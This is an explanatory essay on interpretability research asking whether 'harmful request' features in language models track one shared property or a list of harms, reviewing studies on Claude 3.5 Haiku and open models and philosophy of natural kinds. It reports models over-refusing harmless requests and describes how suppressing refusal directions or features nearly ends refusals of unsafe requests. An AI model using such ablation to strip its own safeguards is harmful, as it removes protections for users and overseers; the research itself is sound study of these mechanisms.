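# What counts as an explanatory feature in interpretability research on trained neural networks

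## What is a feature in a trained network, and when might it be only a list of cases?

Interpretability researchers study what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. They use "feature" to mean an internal unit of the network that they take to represent a property, such as "written in French" or "harmful request". They look for features because the network's own components seldom make sense individually, and because features seem to provide explanations, such as "the model refused because its harmful-request feature was active". Whether such a statement explains the behaviour depends on what activates the feature. The cases that activate it may share something that matters to the behaviour, or they may be several separate kinds of case that only the researchers' label unites.

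### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers come from training on examples. A language model is a network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and predicts the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer adds its results to a running total, so the activation at a late layer is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added.

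An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers. The dot product φ · h(x) measures how strongly a direction φ is present in h(x), the activation that an input x produces. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

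Researchers at first hoped to interpret single neurons, the individual entries in the list. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis. It treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation, since some representations need curved or many-dimensional shapes.

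A probe is the simplest way to look for a property. Researchers collect activations from inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. Success shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a good probe for refusal justifies the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal.

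With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a second, two-layer network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary:

h(x) ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Here each φᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, each aᵢ is the strength of that direction on the input x, and training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the dictionary elements latents because other researchers already use "feature" for several different ideas. Training does not use meanings. A person or another language model assigns them afterwards by looking through the texts on which a latent is most active and writing a label for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that such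 features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so other dictionaries are possible.

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another while the model processes a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a replacement model that uses sparse features in place of the original model's neurons. The nodes of the graph are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the replacement model does not reproduce. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the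 behaviour explained by about a fifth.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph for this prompt ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that promote the word "Austin". Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervention, setting part of the model to a chosen value to see what changes. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method does not explain why the model moves information from one token to another.

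### What "feature" refers to

The word "feature" has no agreed meaning in this research. Joshi and colleagues found it used for individual neurons, directions, dictionary elements and the nodes of circuits, which are the sub-networks that researchers think produce a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion "remains fuzzy". Ameisen and colleagues prefer "feature" to "latent" because they think it better conveys these elements' role in the computation.

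Definitions also differ in how much they require of a feature. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the representation space and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that belongs to a concept, predicts it and is causally relevant to it. Under the second definition, calling something a feature implies that it has passed a causal test. A reader who applies that definition to the first paper may therefore assume there is causal evidence for a subspace when nobody has gathered any.

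All of these usages share a more basic ambiguity about whether a feature is part of the network or part of its input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, collects examples from two founding papers of the field. One mostly uses "feature" for things inside the network, such as edge detectors connected by weights, while the other mostly uses it for things in the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Each paper occasionally uses the word in the other sense.

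Philosophers of mind have a standard distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this distinction to the field. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The content is the external condition that the vehicle stands for, such as the picture showing a dog. Which part of a network carries some content and which content a given part carries are therefore separate questions. For example, an image classifier may have a direction that is active on every photograph of a dog in a test set. Researchers would then have located the vehicle with certainty, but they might still not know whether its content is "dog" or "fluffy thing".

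A label is a short description that researchers attach to a vehicle as a guess at its content. The guess can be wrong even when the direction is real and easy to find. It can also be wrong because no good words for the content exist. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are coherent, reusable units of information in a network but have no natural human description. Philosophers also disagree about what fixes content. Candidates include the inputs that activate a vehicle, the behaviour it causes, the examples in training and its relations to other vehicles, and nobody has settled which of them determines content in a neural network.

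These are easier to keep apart if "feature" refers only to the internal unit, "latent" to an element of an SAE's dictionary, "label" to the verbal description, and "property" to something in the input.

### Explanation and what it answers

An explanation of why or how something happened has two parts, the thing explained and the thing that explains it. For example, a language model might have refused a request for a poison recipe because an active feature raised the probability of refusing. Williams and colleagues describe the aim of the field as mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a phenomenon by the parts of a system, what those parts do and how they are organised. They say the work begins with a careful description of the phenomenon, because researchers who describe a behaviour badly may explain the wrong thing.

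Whether citing a single feature is a good explanation depends on the phenomenon being explained. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research into why a model made one particular decision from research into how it solves a general class of problems, and they place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. If the question is why the model refused one request about forging cheques, "because a part of it that detects fraud was active" may be a good answer, with no need to mention weapons or poison. But if the question is why the model refuses weapons, fraud and poisoning requests alike, an answer that cites a single feature implies that one thing accounts for the whole pattern, and this needs to be checked.

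### One property or a list

Researchers might find a unit in a language model that is active on requests about weapons, fraud and poisoning but inactive on requests for recipes and holiday plans, and label it "harmful request". Activation is a matter of degree, but for simplicity we count the unit as active when its activation passes some threshold.

On one reading the unit computes a property that its cases share. Let s(x) be true when the request x asks for help in doing harm. Then

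the unit is active on x when s(x).

On another reading the network has separate detectors for separate subjects, and the unit is active whenever any of them is. Let c₁(x) be true when x is about weapons, c₂(x) when it is about fraud and c₃(x) when it is about poisoning. Then

the unit is active on x when c₁(x) or c₂(x) or c₃(x).

The two formulas have given the same result on every request so far, and the label fits both. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available interactions cannot tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

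A third possibility, between these two readings, is that the unit responds to a cluster of overlapping similarities. Suppose it becomes active when a request involves at least two of three things: a dangerous material, a potential victim, and a way around a safeguard. The weapons requests involve a dangerous material and a way around a safeguard, the fraud requests involve a way around a safeguard and a victim, and the poisoning requests involve a victim and a dangerous material. Any two kinds of request have an ingredient in common, but no ingredient is common to all three, so the unit doesn't track a single shared ingredient. It is still more than a list of cases, because it can respond to a new kind of request that resembles the old ones closely enough.

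New requests pull the readings apart:

| Request | Shared property | List of subjects | Overlapping cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapons, fraud and poisoning requests already seen | active | active | active |
| The recipes and holiday plans already seen | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| First aid for a child who has swallowed bleach | inactive | active | active |
| Getting past the lock on a former partner's phone to track her | active | inactive | active |
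| A leaflet abusing a minority | active | inactive | inactive |

The contrast is less clean than the formulas suggest, for two reasons. First, anyone can turn a list into a single property by defining s(x) as "c₁(x) or c₂(x) or c₃(x)" and naming the result. The shared-property reading therefore adds something only if a request can have s without falling under any of the listed subjects, as the phone-tracking request does. Second, the entries in a list can themselves include the shared property. If c₃ means "asks for help in poisoning someone", and the other entries have the same form, then the first-aid request no longer triggers the unit, but only because each entry now contains the idea of helping to do harm.

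Finding that a unit receives input from many separate detectors also does little to settle whether a feature is only a list of cases. An image classifier might recognise dogs facing left and dogs facing right by different routes and combine the results, but all the cases would still be dogs. Lindsey and colleagues report roughly this wiring behind "harmful request" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for particular harms feed more general ones, and such wiring fits more than one of the readings. Here, a feature is disjunctive when it is active on any of many separately detected kinds of case that share nothing else relevant to the explanation. A stronger explanation needs a commonality, a property that all the cases share and on which the behaviour depends. Philosophers have long argued over whether a mere disjunction of kinds can explain anything.

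The difference matters in practice because people want to use features on inputs that nobody has tested. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. A developer who sets an alarm on the "harmful request" unit relies on such a prediction. If the unit computes the shared property, the alarm will go off for the phone-tracking request. If the unit only combines three subject detectors, the alarm will miss that request and go off for the worried parent, and a thousand more tests with weapons, fraud and poisoning would not reveal either mistake.

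Predicting when the unit activates also differs from predicting what the model does. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be its only representation of refusal. A refusal on a new kind of request therefore does not by itself show that this unit has the broader content, because the model might refuse the phone-tracking request by some other route while the unit stays inactive.

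## What have researchers found when they looked for a feature for harmful requests?

The most detailed account of a "harmful request" feature concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model came to refuse one request, then followed the features they found across many other prompts. Other groups have worked mainly on small open models, whose activations anyone can read. They have studied whether these models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal, and whether refusal depends on one direction or several.

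### One refusal, traced backwards

The request was to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. The model refused, although it will write an advertisement for either substance alone. Anthropic had trained it to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers treated the word "I" as a stand-in for the decision to refuse and worked backwards from that word.

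Their replacement model had 30 million features across all layers. It copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens, and treated them as fixed. Even after pruning, the graph contained many features with similar meanings, so the researchers grouped these by hand and drew each group as one node. The "harmful request" node is therefore a set of features that the researchers judged to belong together. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not regroup the features to suit the results.

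The graph starts from features for the words "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia". A group for the dangers of mixing cleaning products and the features marking the text as a human's request to an assistant both lead into the "harmful request" group. That group leads to one for "the assistant should refuse", and then to features that promote "I" as the start of a refusal. The researchers say the boundaries between these last groups are fuzzy in practice. The assistant and refusal features also suppress features for warning the user.

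To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model and recorded its most likely reply. With the group for the dangers of mixing suppressed, the refusal features became inactive and the model wrote the advertisement, adding a warning only later. Without the "harmful request" group, it did not refuse at once, but the text read more like a public safety notice than an advertisement. Without the features for human and assistant, it opened with a warning. The researchers gave most weight to these changes in the reply, because some of the internal changes follow automatically from the way they intervened.

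With the "harmful request" group suppressed, the reply still included a safety notice, so information about the danger must have reached it by some other route. The group helped produce the refusal, but it was not the model's only representation of the danger.

The example also raises doubts about the label "harmful request", since someone who wants an advertisement for cleaning products isn't asking for help in hurting anyone. If the features have a single content, it must be broad enough to cover requests that would be dangerous to fulfil whatever the user intends. The model accepts requests that mention only bleach or only ammonia, so a list of forbidden words would not explain the refusal. A list of dangerous situations would explain it if the list included mixing bleach with ammonia, and the graph does contain features for that danger. A single prompt cannot show whether the general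 features respond to danger as such or to a collection of known dangers.

Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. They call their selection of cases a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. Their method also cannot explain why a feature stayed inactive, which limits its use for studying why a model failed to recognise a harmful request.

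### What activates the harmful-request features

To look beyond a single prompt, the researchers used what they call global weights, which estimate how strongly each feature affects each other feature regardless of the prompt. They looked for features that feed into a general "harmful request" feature, and many of these corresponded to specific harms or categories of harm, such as assassination, criminals and blackmail. When they followed the weights in the other direction, they found refusal features deeper in the model.

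The researchers checked this picture with attribution graphs for 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. Their effects on the rest of the network fell loosely into several groups by meaning. The researchers concluded that the mechanism is more complicated than a single linear classifier sorting requests into two classes. In this account, many specific inputs converge on a family of related features rather than on a single "harmful request" feature.

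Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model may learn many separate categories of harm in pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further to behave as an assistant, may then connect these categories so that they activate general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. The features for particular harms were mostly active on ordinary text, while the general ones were typically active in conversations with an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text also contained very few refusal features.

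The finding about dictionaries is weaker than it looks, because a dictionary trained on text without refusals might lack refusal features even if the model had them. An earlier paper on open models, *Base LLMs refuse too*, reported that base models, which have had pretraining but no fine-tuning, can already refuse. It also reported that a refusal direction taken from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B works in the base versions. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen or redirect connections that already exist.

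A direct request for bomb-making instructions showed more clearly which inputs activate the harmful-request features. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making a bomb, then features for requests about dangerous weapons, and finally the features for harmful requests and refusals. In another conversation, the model had written the word "bomb" but had not yet refused, and its harm-related features were only weakly active. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word, "harmful request" features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to no more than 6%.

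In at least this case, the input that mattered was the action of making a bomb, and the subject of bombs had little effect by itself. We would expect the opposite from a pure list of subjects, but the result still fits a list of separate harmful actions.

A follow-up note by Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, which Anthropic asks readers to treat as preliminary, makes even this less tidy. One harmful-request feature had looked as if it was specifically about making bombs, because the example texts published with it were mostly of that kind. The researchers wrote more varied prompts and measured the feature's activation as a share of its highest value on the published examples:

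| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| google anarchist_cookbook.pdf | 88.5% |
| How do I make a bomb? | 78.8% |
| What's in The Anarchist Cookbook? | 78.2% |
| harmful content, e.g., advice on planning attacks | 70.3% |
| How do you make a chemical weapon? | 67.6% |

The feature was as active on a question about what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a book known for its instructions on explosives, as it was on a request to make a bomb. Yet the question is not clearly a request for help in doing harm. Overlapping similarities among the prompts explain these numbers at least as well as a single property shared by all of them. The researchers chose the prompts by hand while searching for things that activate the feature, so the table doesn't show how often it is active on harmless requests.

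Chen and Lindsey also found a refusal that they could not explain. When they wrote "bomb" with spaces between its letters, the model refused even a harmless question about how to detect one, and replied as though the user had asked how to create explosives. In their graph for a version of the prompt that asked how to make a bomb, the features for "bomb" fed the harmful-request features directly, with no sign of the features for making one. But one of those "bomb" features was more active on an ordinary question about detecting bombs, which the model answered, so it could not have caused the refusal alone. Most of the remaining input came from the graph's error terms, which researchers cannot interpret. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the model learned in training to refuse text disguised this way, but say they have no direct evidence. If they are right, one of the conditions that activate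 the harmful-request features is unrelated to harm.

Small open models also have topic-specific features that feed into refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examined Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, on three prompts that the model answered but came close to refusing. For a prompt about a laboratory experiment, the researchers found a sparse-autoencoder latent for "infectious disease". Activating it more strongly made the model refuse, in words that matched the latent's subject. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) reports that the features it found often correlate with the tokens on which they activate. Both results suggest that many specific features feed into refusal, some tied closely to wording.

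Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a network might nevertheless group such inputs. They describe a feature as a "conceptual unifier" that brings diverse inputs under one abstraction useful for the task. They also distinguish three tests of a feature's label. A feature is sensitive if it is active whenever the property is present, specific if it reaches its highest activations only then, and causally efficacious if changing it changes the output. The harmful-request features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do best on the causal test, and the question about the book casts doubt on their specificity.

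On their account, a network learns to distinguish inputs only where this helps it produce the right output. A model could therefore group requests about weapons with requests about fraud simply because it has to refuse both. "Request to refuse" would then be a more accurate label than "harmful request".

### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a feature for harmfulness is hard to tell apart from a feature for refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore used cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They worked with chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after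 the formatting markers that close the user's turn.

At each token they computed the average activation for harmful instructions that the model refused, μ₁, and for harmless instructions that it answered, μ₀. They then scored any other activation h by

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score means h is closer to the harmful, refused instructions. The informative cases are harmful instructions the model answered and harmless ones it refused. For example, Llama 3 refused a harmless request to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, to make money.

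At the last token of the instruction, the model's mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness. Harmful instructions scored as harmful even when the model answered them, and harmless ones scored as harmless even when it refused. At the last token of the prompt, the mistakes instead grouped by whether the model refused. The harmless instructions it refused came from XSTest, which includes innocent questions containing alarming words such as "kill", so a simple list of alarming words does not explain the result. The harmless average did include other XSTest questions, which may resemble the test cases in style, but style alone would not explain why the grouping changes between the two tokens.

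Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the end of the instruction. They defined a refusal direction similarly at the end of the prompt. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1. To show that this is low, they compared new instructions with the refusal direction. The similarity averaged 0.57 for instructions the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

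The harmfulness and refusal directions can both make a model refuse, but they have different effects on its answers about whether an instruction is harmful. The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations. Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2. To separate the two directions' effects, the researchers added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. "No", a word typical of refusals, now meant that the instruction was harmless. Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them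 at "No".

This counts against the idea that "harmful request" is only another name for "request to refuse", but it does not show that harmfulness is one property. When the researchers computed a separate direction for each category of risk, the harmfulness directions differed more from one another than the refusal directions did. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, against 0.89 for the corresponding refusal direction. Steering also worked best with the direction from the matching category. The model's representations of different kinds of harm seem to be partly separate at the end of the instruction and much more alike just before it replies. Zhao and colleagues describe the work as an existence proof, and say that larger models may differ and that the representations of harmfulness and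 refusal could be interleaved.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that harmfulness and refusal are separate, with some qualifications. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similarity of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama effect disappeared when the researchers compared it with a push of the same size in a random direction, so they base their causal claim on Qwen alone. They also examined what refusal depends on in four models. In two it depended on harm, though the evidence for one of these was only correlational. In the third it depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was indeterminate. The property that refused requests share may therefore differ from model to model.

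*HARC* (2026) adds that the similarity between the directions varies with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers, so a similarity measured at one layer doesn't show how separate they are in the model as a whole.

The best evidence that harmfulness is more than a list of words comes from a multilingual model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) computed a harm direction for each of several languages. In a middle layer, the average similarity was 0.95 between the directions for different Indian languages and 0.90 between those for English and the Indian languages. In the same layer, a probe for the language of the text was right only 40% of the time, down from 99.6% in an early layer. Separate word lists for each language would not explain why the harm directions are so similar. The change that accompanied refusal was again nearly at right angles to the harm direction,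 with a similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer.

Such a direction could still combine "weapons in any language" with "fraud in any language", so the result is stronger evidence about different wordings of the same harm than about different kinds of harm. The signal was also weak. The averages for harmful and harmless requests were at most 0.95 standard deviations apart, so the two groups overlapped a lot. The corresponding figure for GPT-OSS in the four-model study was 5.01.

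A preliminary study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), published in *Circuits Updates*, suggests a similar division between harm and refusal at the level of single features. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When a sentence before the question said that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The features that mark a correct answer were still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which option was correct.

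The researchers attributed most of the effect to a single feature, which they labelled "refuse and redirect" because it is active where the assistant detects harm and offers an alternative. Suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing the harm-detection feature they had identified on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy. One of their interpretations is that the model assesses harm across many layers and the results then combine in the refusal feature. Many inputs would then be joined into one unit, but the unit would represent a kind of response. They caution that their features did not capture everything that affected the refusal feature.

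The base model showed no such drop in accuracy. This is consistent with fine-tuning having built the connection, but Goel and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism already existed and only spread to new contexts.

### One direction or several

In 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reported that refusal depended largely on one direction in several families of open models. Researchers have since looked for other directions with the same effect and compared different kinds of refusal.

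*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search for further directions that affect refusal but are representationally independent of the original one, meaning that intervening on either barely changes how strongly the other is present. The researchers found several, each with a clearly larger effect than a random direction, though the effect shrank as they added more. They suggest that the search may have become too constrained, or that a model may contain only a limited number of such directions. They conclude that several independent mechanisms mediate refusal. Because the search selects directions by their effect on refusal, it does not show which requests make the model use each one.

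In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, drawn from four public datasets. Some sets concerned crime, hate speech or other unsafe content. Others contained prompts that were too incomplete to answer or asked for something the model cannot do, and one contained harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each set, they computed a direction from 32 of its prompts and 32 ordinary ones. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat.

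On Gemma, the similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. The directions for unsafe content resembled one another more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests. The researchers call the directions distinct, but a similarity of 0.5 is a good deal of overlap, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Suppose that each of two directions u and v, both of length 1, has a common part s and a private part, p or q:

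u = a·s + b·p and v = a·s + b·q, with a² + b² = 1

If s, p and q also have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, the similarity of u and v is a². A similarity of 0.5 then means the common part accounts for half of each direction's squared length. Some of that overlap may come from the method, because most of the sets used the same pool of ordinary prompts for comparison.

A large component shared by the directions would help explain the steering results. The researchers tested every direction on 200 prompts, divided equally among harmful and harmless requests that Gemma had refused or answered. Steering with any of the directions raised refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts until the model declined nearly everything. For example, a direction computed from incomplete questions also made the model refuse dangerous requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they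 produced, which could be citing a policy, asking for missing information or deflecting the question.

Suppressing a direction had a less uniform effect. Suppressing the direction for unsafe content nearly ended refusals of unsafe requests, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), which also studied Gemma-2-9B-it, found a comparable pattern with sparse-autoencoder latents. It compared requests for harmful content with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is. Suppressing the latents aligned with one category selectively reduced refusals in that category. These suppression results suggest that partly independent units lead to refusal. That is compatible with the single shared effect suggested by steering towards refusal,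 because one effect can have several causes.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has such a separate route. When someone asks which sport an invented person plays, the model apologises and declines, much as it does for a dangerous request. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to "can't answer" features, which are active by default in conversations unless features for familiar people and topics suppress them. In this account, the model declines because nothing has suppressed the "can't answer" features, and harm plays no part in the refusal.

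The number of directions therefore depends on what a study counts as a refusal. The evidence for a common direction is stronger among harmful requests alone. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the directions for refusing harmful requests were highly consistent across tasks, and that suppressing a single direction cut the refusal rate on these requests from 68% to 20%. However, when the model wrongly refused harmless requests, their activations lay among those of requests it answered. Zhao and colleagues had found that the activations of such requests were grouped with those of other refused requests at the end of the prompt. The two studies used different prompts, and their disagreement is a reason not to assume that every refusal relies on the same representation.

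Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for what the kinds of refusal share. For each set of prompts, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on requests the model rightly refused than on harmless requests it answered, and kept the top ten. Many of these latents recurred across the sets, forming what the researchers call a reusable core, while a long tail of others was specific to a topic or style. They took the activations at the token just before the reply, where they think the model commits to a response. A latent that weapons and fraud requests share at that point may represent only the coming refusal. The researchers propose repeating the analysis at earlier layers and at the end of the user's instruction to find out whether the model represents something common to the requests themselves.

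## Why would a large disjunction of cases fail to explain?

The experiments on harmful requests leave open whether the features involved track something the requests share, or group together several kinds of harm that have in common only that the model refuses them. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what is wrong with such mixed categories, mostly using examples such as gems, money and pain. Their main complaint is that when a category joins unlike things, what we learn about some members may be no evidence about the others, and a generalisation about the category gives us no reason to expect anything of an unexamined case.

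### Grue and projectibility

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If E(x) means that someone examines x before t, then

x is grue when (E(x) and x is green) or (not E(x) and x is blue).

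Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But the two generalisations disagree about emeralds that nobody examines until after t. If all emeralds are grue, those emeralds are blue, which nobody expects. Goodman calls "green" projectible, meaning that finding some emeralds to be green is evidence about the others, and says that "grue" is not projectible.

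Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because it is a disjunction that mentions a time, since whether a word has that form depends on the vocabulary we start from. He paired "grue" (green if examined before t and blue otherwise) with "bleen" (blue if examined before t and green otherwise). Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would look like the odd disjunction. We therefore cannot recognise a bad category from the form of its definition, and naming a list of cases does not make it a good category.

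Goodman proposed instead that "green" is projectible because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. This answer is awkward for interpretability. "Harmful" is well entrenched in English, which gives us some confidence in predictions about harmful things. But a network learns to group requests during its own training, so the word's history in English is no evidence that a unit labelled "harmful request" groups them as we would.

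### Money and the sciences above physics

Most sciences use categories whose members differ physically. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when many different lower-level states can play the same role or have the same higher-level property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

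Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, defended such categories with an example from economics. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good. When two kinds of money have the same face value, people spend the worse kind and keep the better. Some monetary exchanges involve strings of shell beads, others dollar bills, and others signed cheques. A physical description that covered them all would be a huge disjunction, and Fodor thought it would almost certainly not appear in a law of physics. Yet monetary exchanges have interesting things in common, and Gresham's law, if true, describes one of them.

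Fodor thought that only some true descriptions pick out categories fit for science. Things are often moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such events. He called a category a natural kind if it appears in the laws of some science. He admitted that this definition is circular, because people who disagree about which categories are kinds will probably disagree about which generalisations are laws.

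His account of how the levels fit together starts from a law of economics or psychology, S₁ → S₂, which says that events of one kind bring about events of another. Each S₁ event is also a physical event of some type P₁, P₂ and so on, and each S₂ event is a physical event of some type Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Physics has a separate law for each route:

P₁ → Q₁, P₂ → Q₂, P₃ → Q₃, …

We could join these into one statement, "P₁ or P₂ or P₃ brings about Q₁ or Q₂ or Q₃". Fodor accepted that the statement would be true but denied that it would be a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat. It does not seem to be a further law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat, although this follows from the other two.

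The same picture allows higher-level laws to have exceptions. Suppose a physical type P₉ also counts as S₁, but no physical law connects it to any of the Qs. Then a P₉ event will be an S₁ event that is not followed by an S₂ event. Economists could avoid such exceptions by recognising a separate kind of money for every physical form that money takes. They would then have no generalisations about money, so Fodor thought it better to accept the exceptions.

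The monetary exchanges in Fodor's example form a disjunction when described physically, but they share an economic role. His defence of money therefore does not extend to what we call a disjunctive feature, whose cases share nothing at any level that matters to the explanation. If a researcher finds that weapons requests and fraud requests produce quite different activations, that does not yet show that the "harmful request" feature is disjunctive, because the requests may still share something at another level.

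### Kim's argument from jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that pain has many different realisers but drew nearly the opposite of the usual conclusion, a reversal also noted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*.

Kim's analogy was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. "Jade is green" is therefore a conjunction of "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green". Suppose we examine millions of samples of jade, find that all are green, and then learn from our records that every one was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none that nephrite is, even though every sample was green jade. Kim concluded that jade is not a projectible category.

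He supported this with a more general argument, which Block (1996) retells with a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. Suppose 50,000 arthritis patients have taken ibuprofen and it helped all of them. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If that disjunction were projectible, the same records would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus. That includes everyone with lupus, so we would have confirmed a claim about lupus without seeing any patient who had it. The same reasoning would work for any other disease.

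Suppose that, before examining any samples, we give "all jadeite is green" and "all nephrite is green" a probability of 0.5 each and treat them as independent. The probability that all jade is green is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we see enough green jadeite to be practically certain that all jadeite is green, the probability that all jade is green rises to 0.5. It has doubled, but only because we checked the jadeite, and the probability that all nephrite is green is still 0.5.

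Similarly, successful tests on weapons requests alone would make the claim "this unit is active on harmful requests" more probable, even if they provided no evidence about requests involving fraud.

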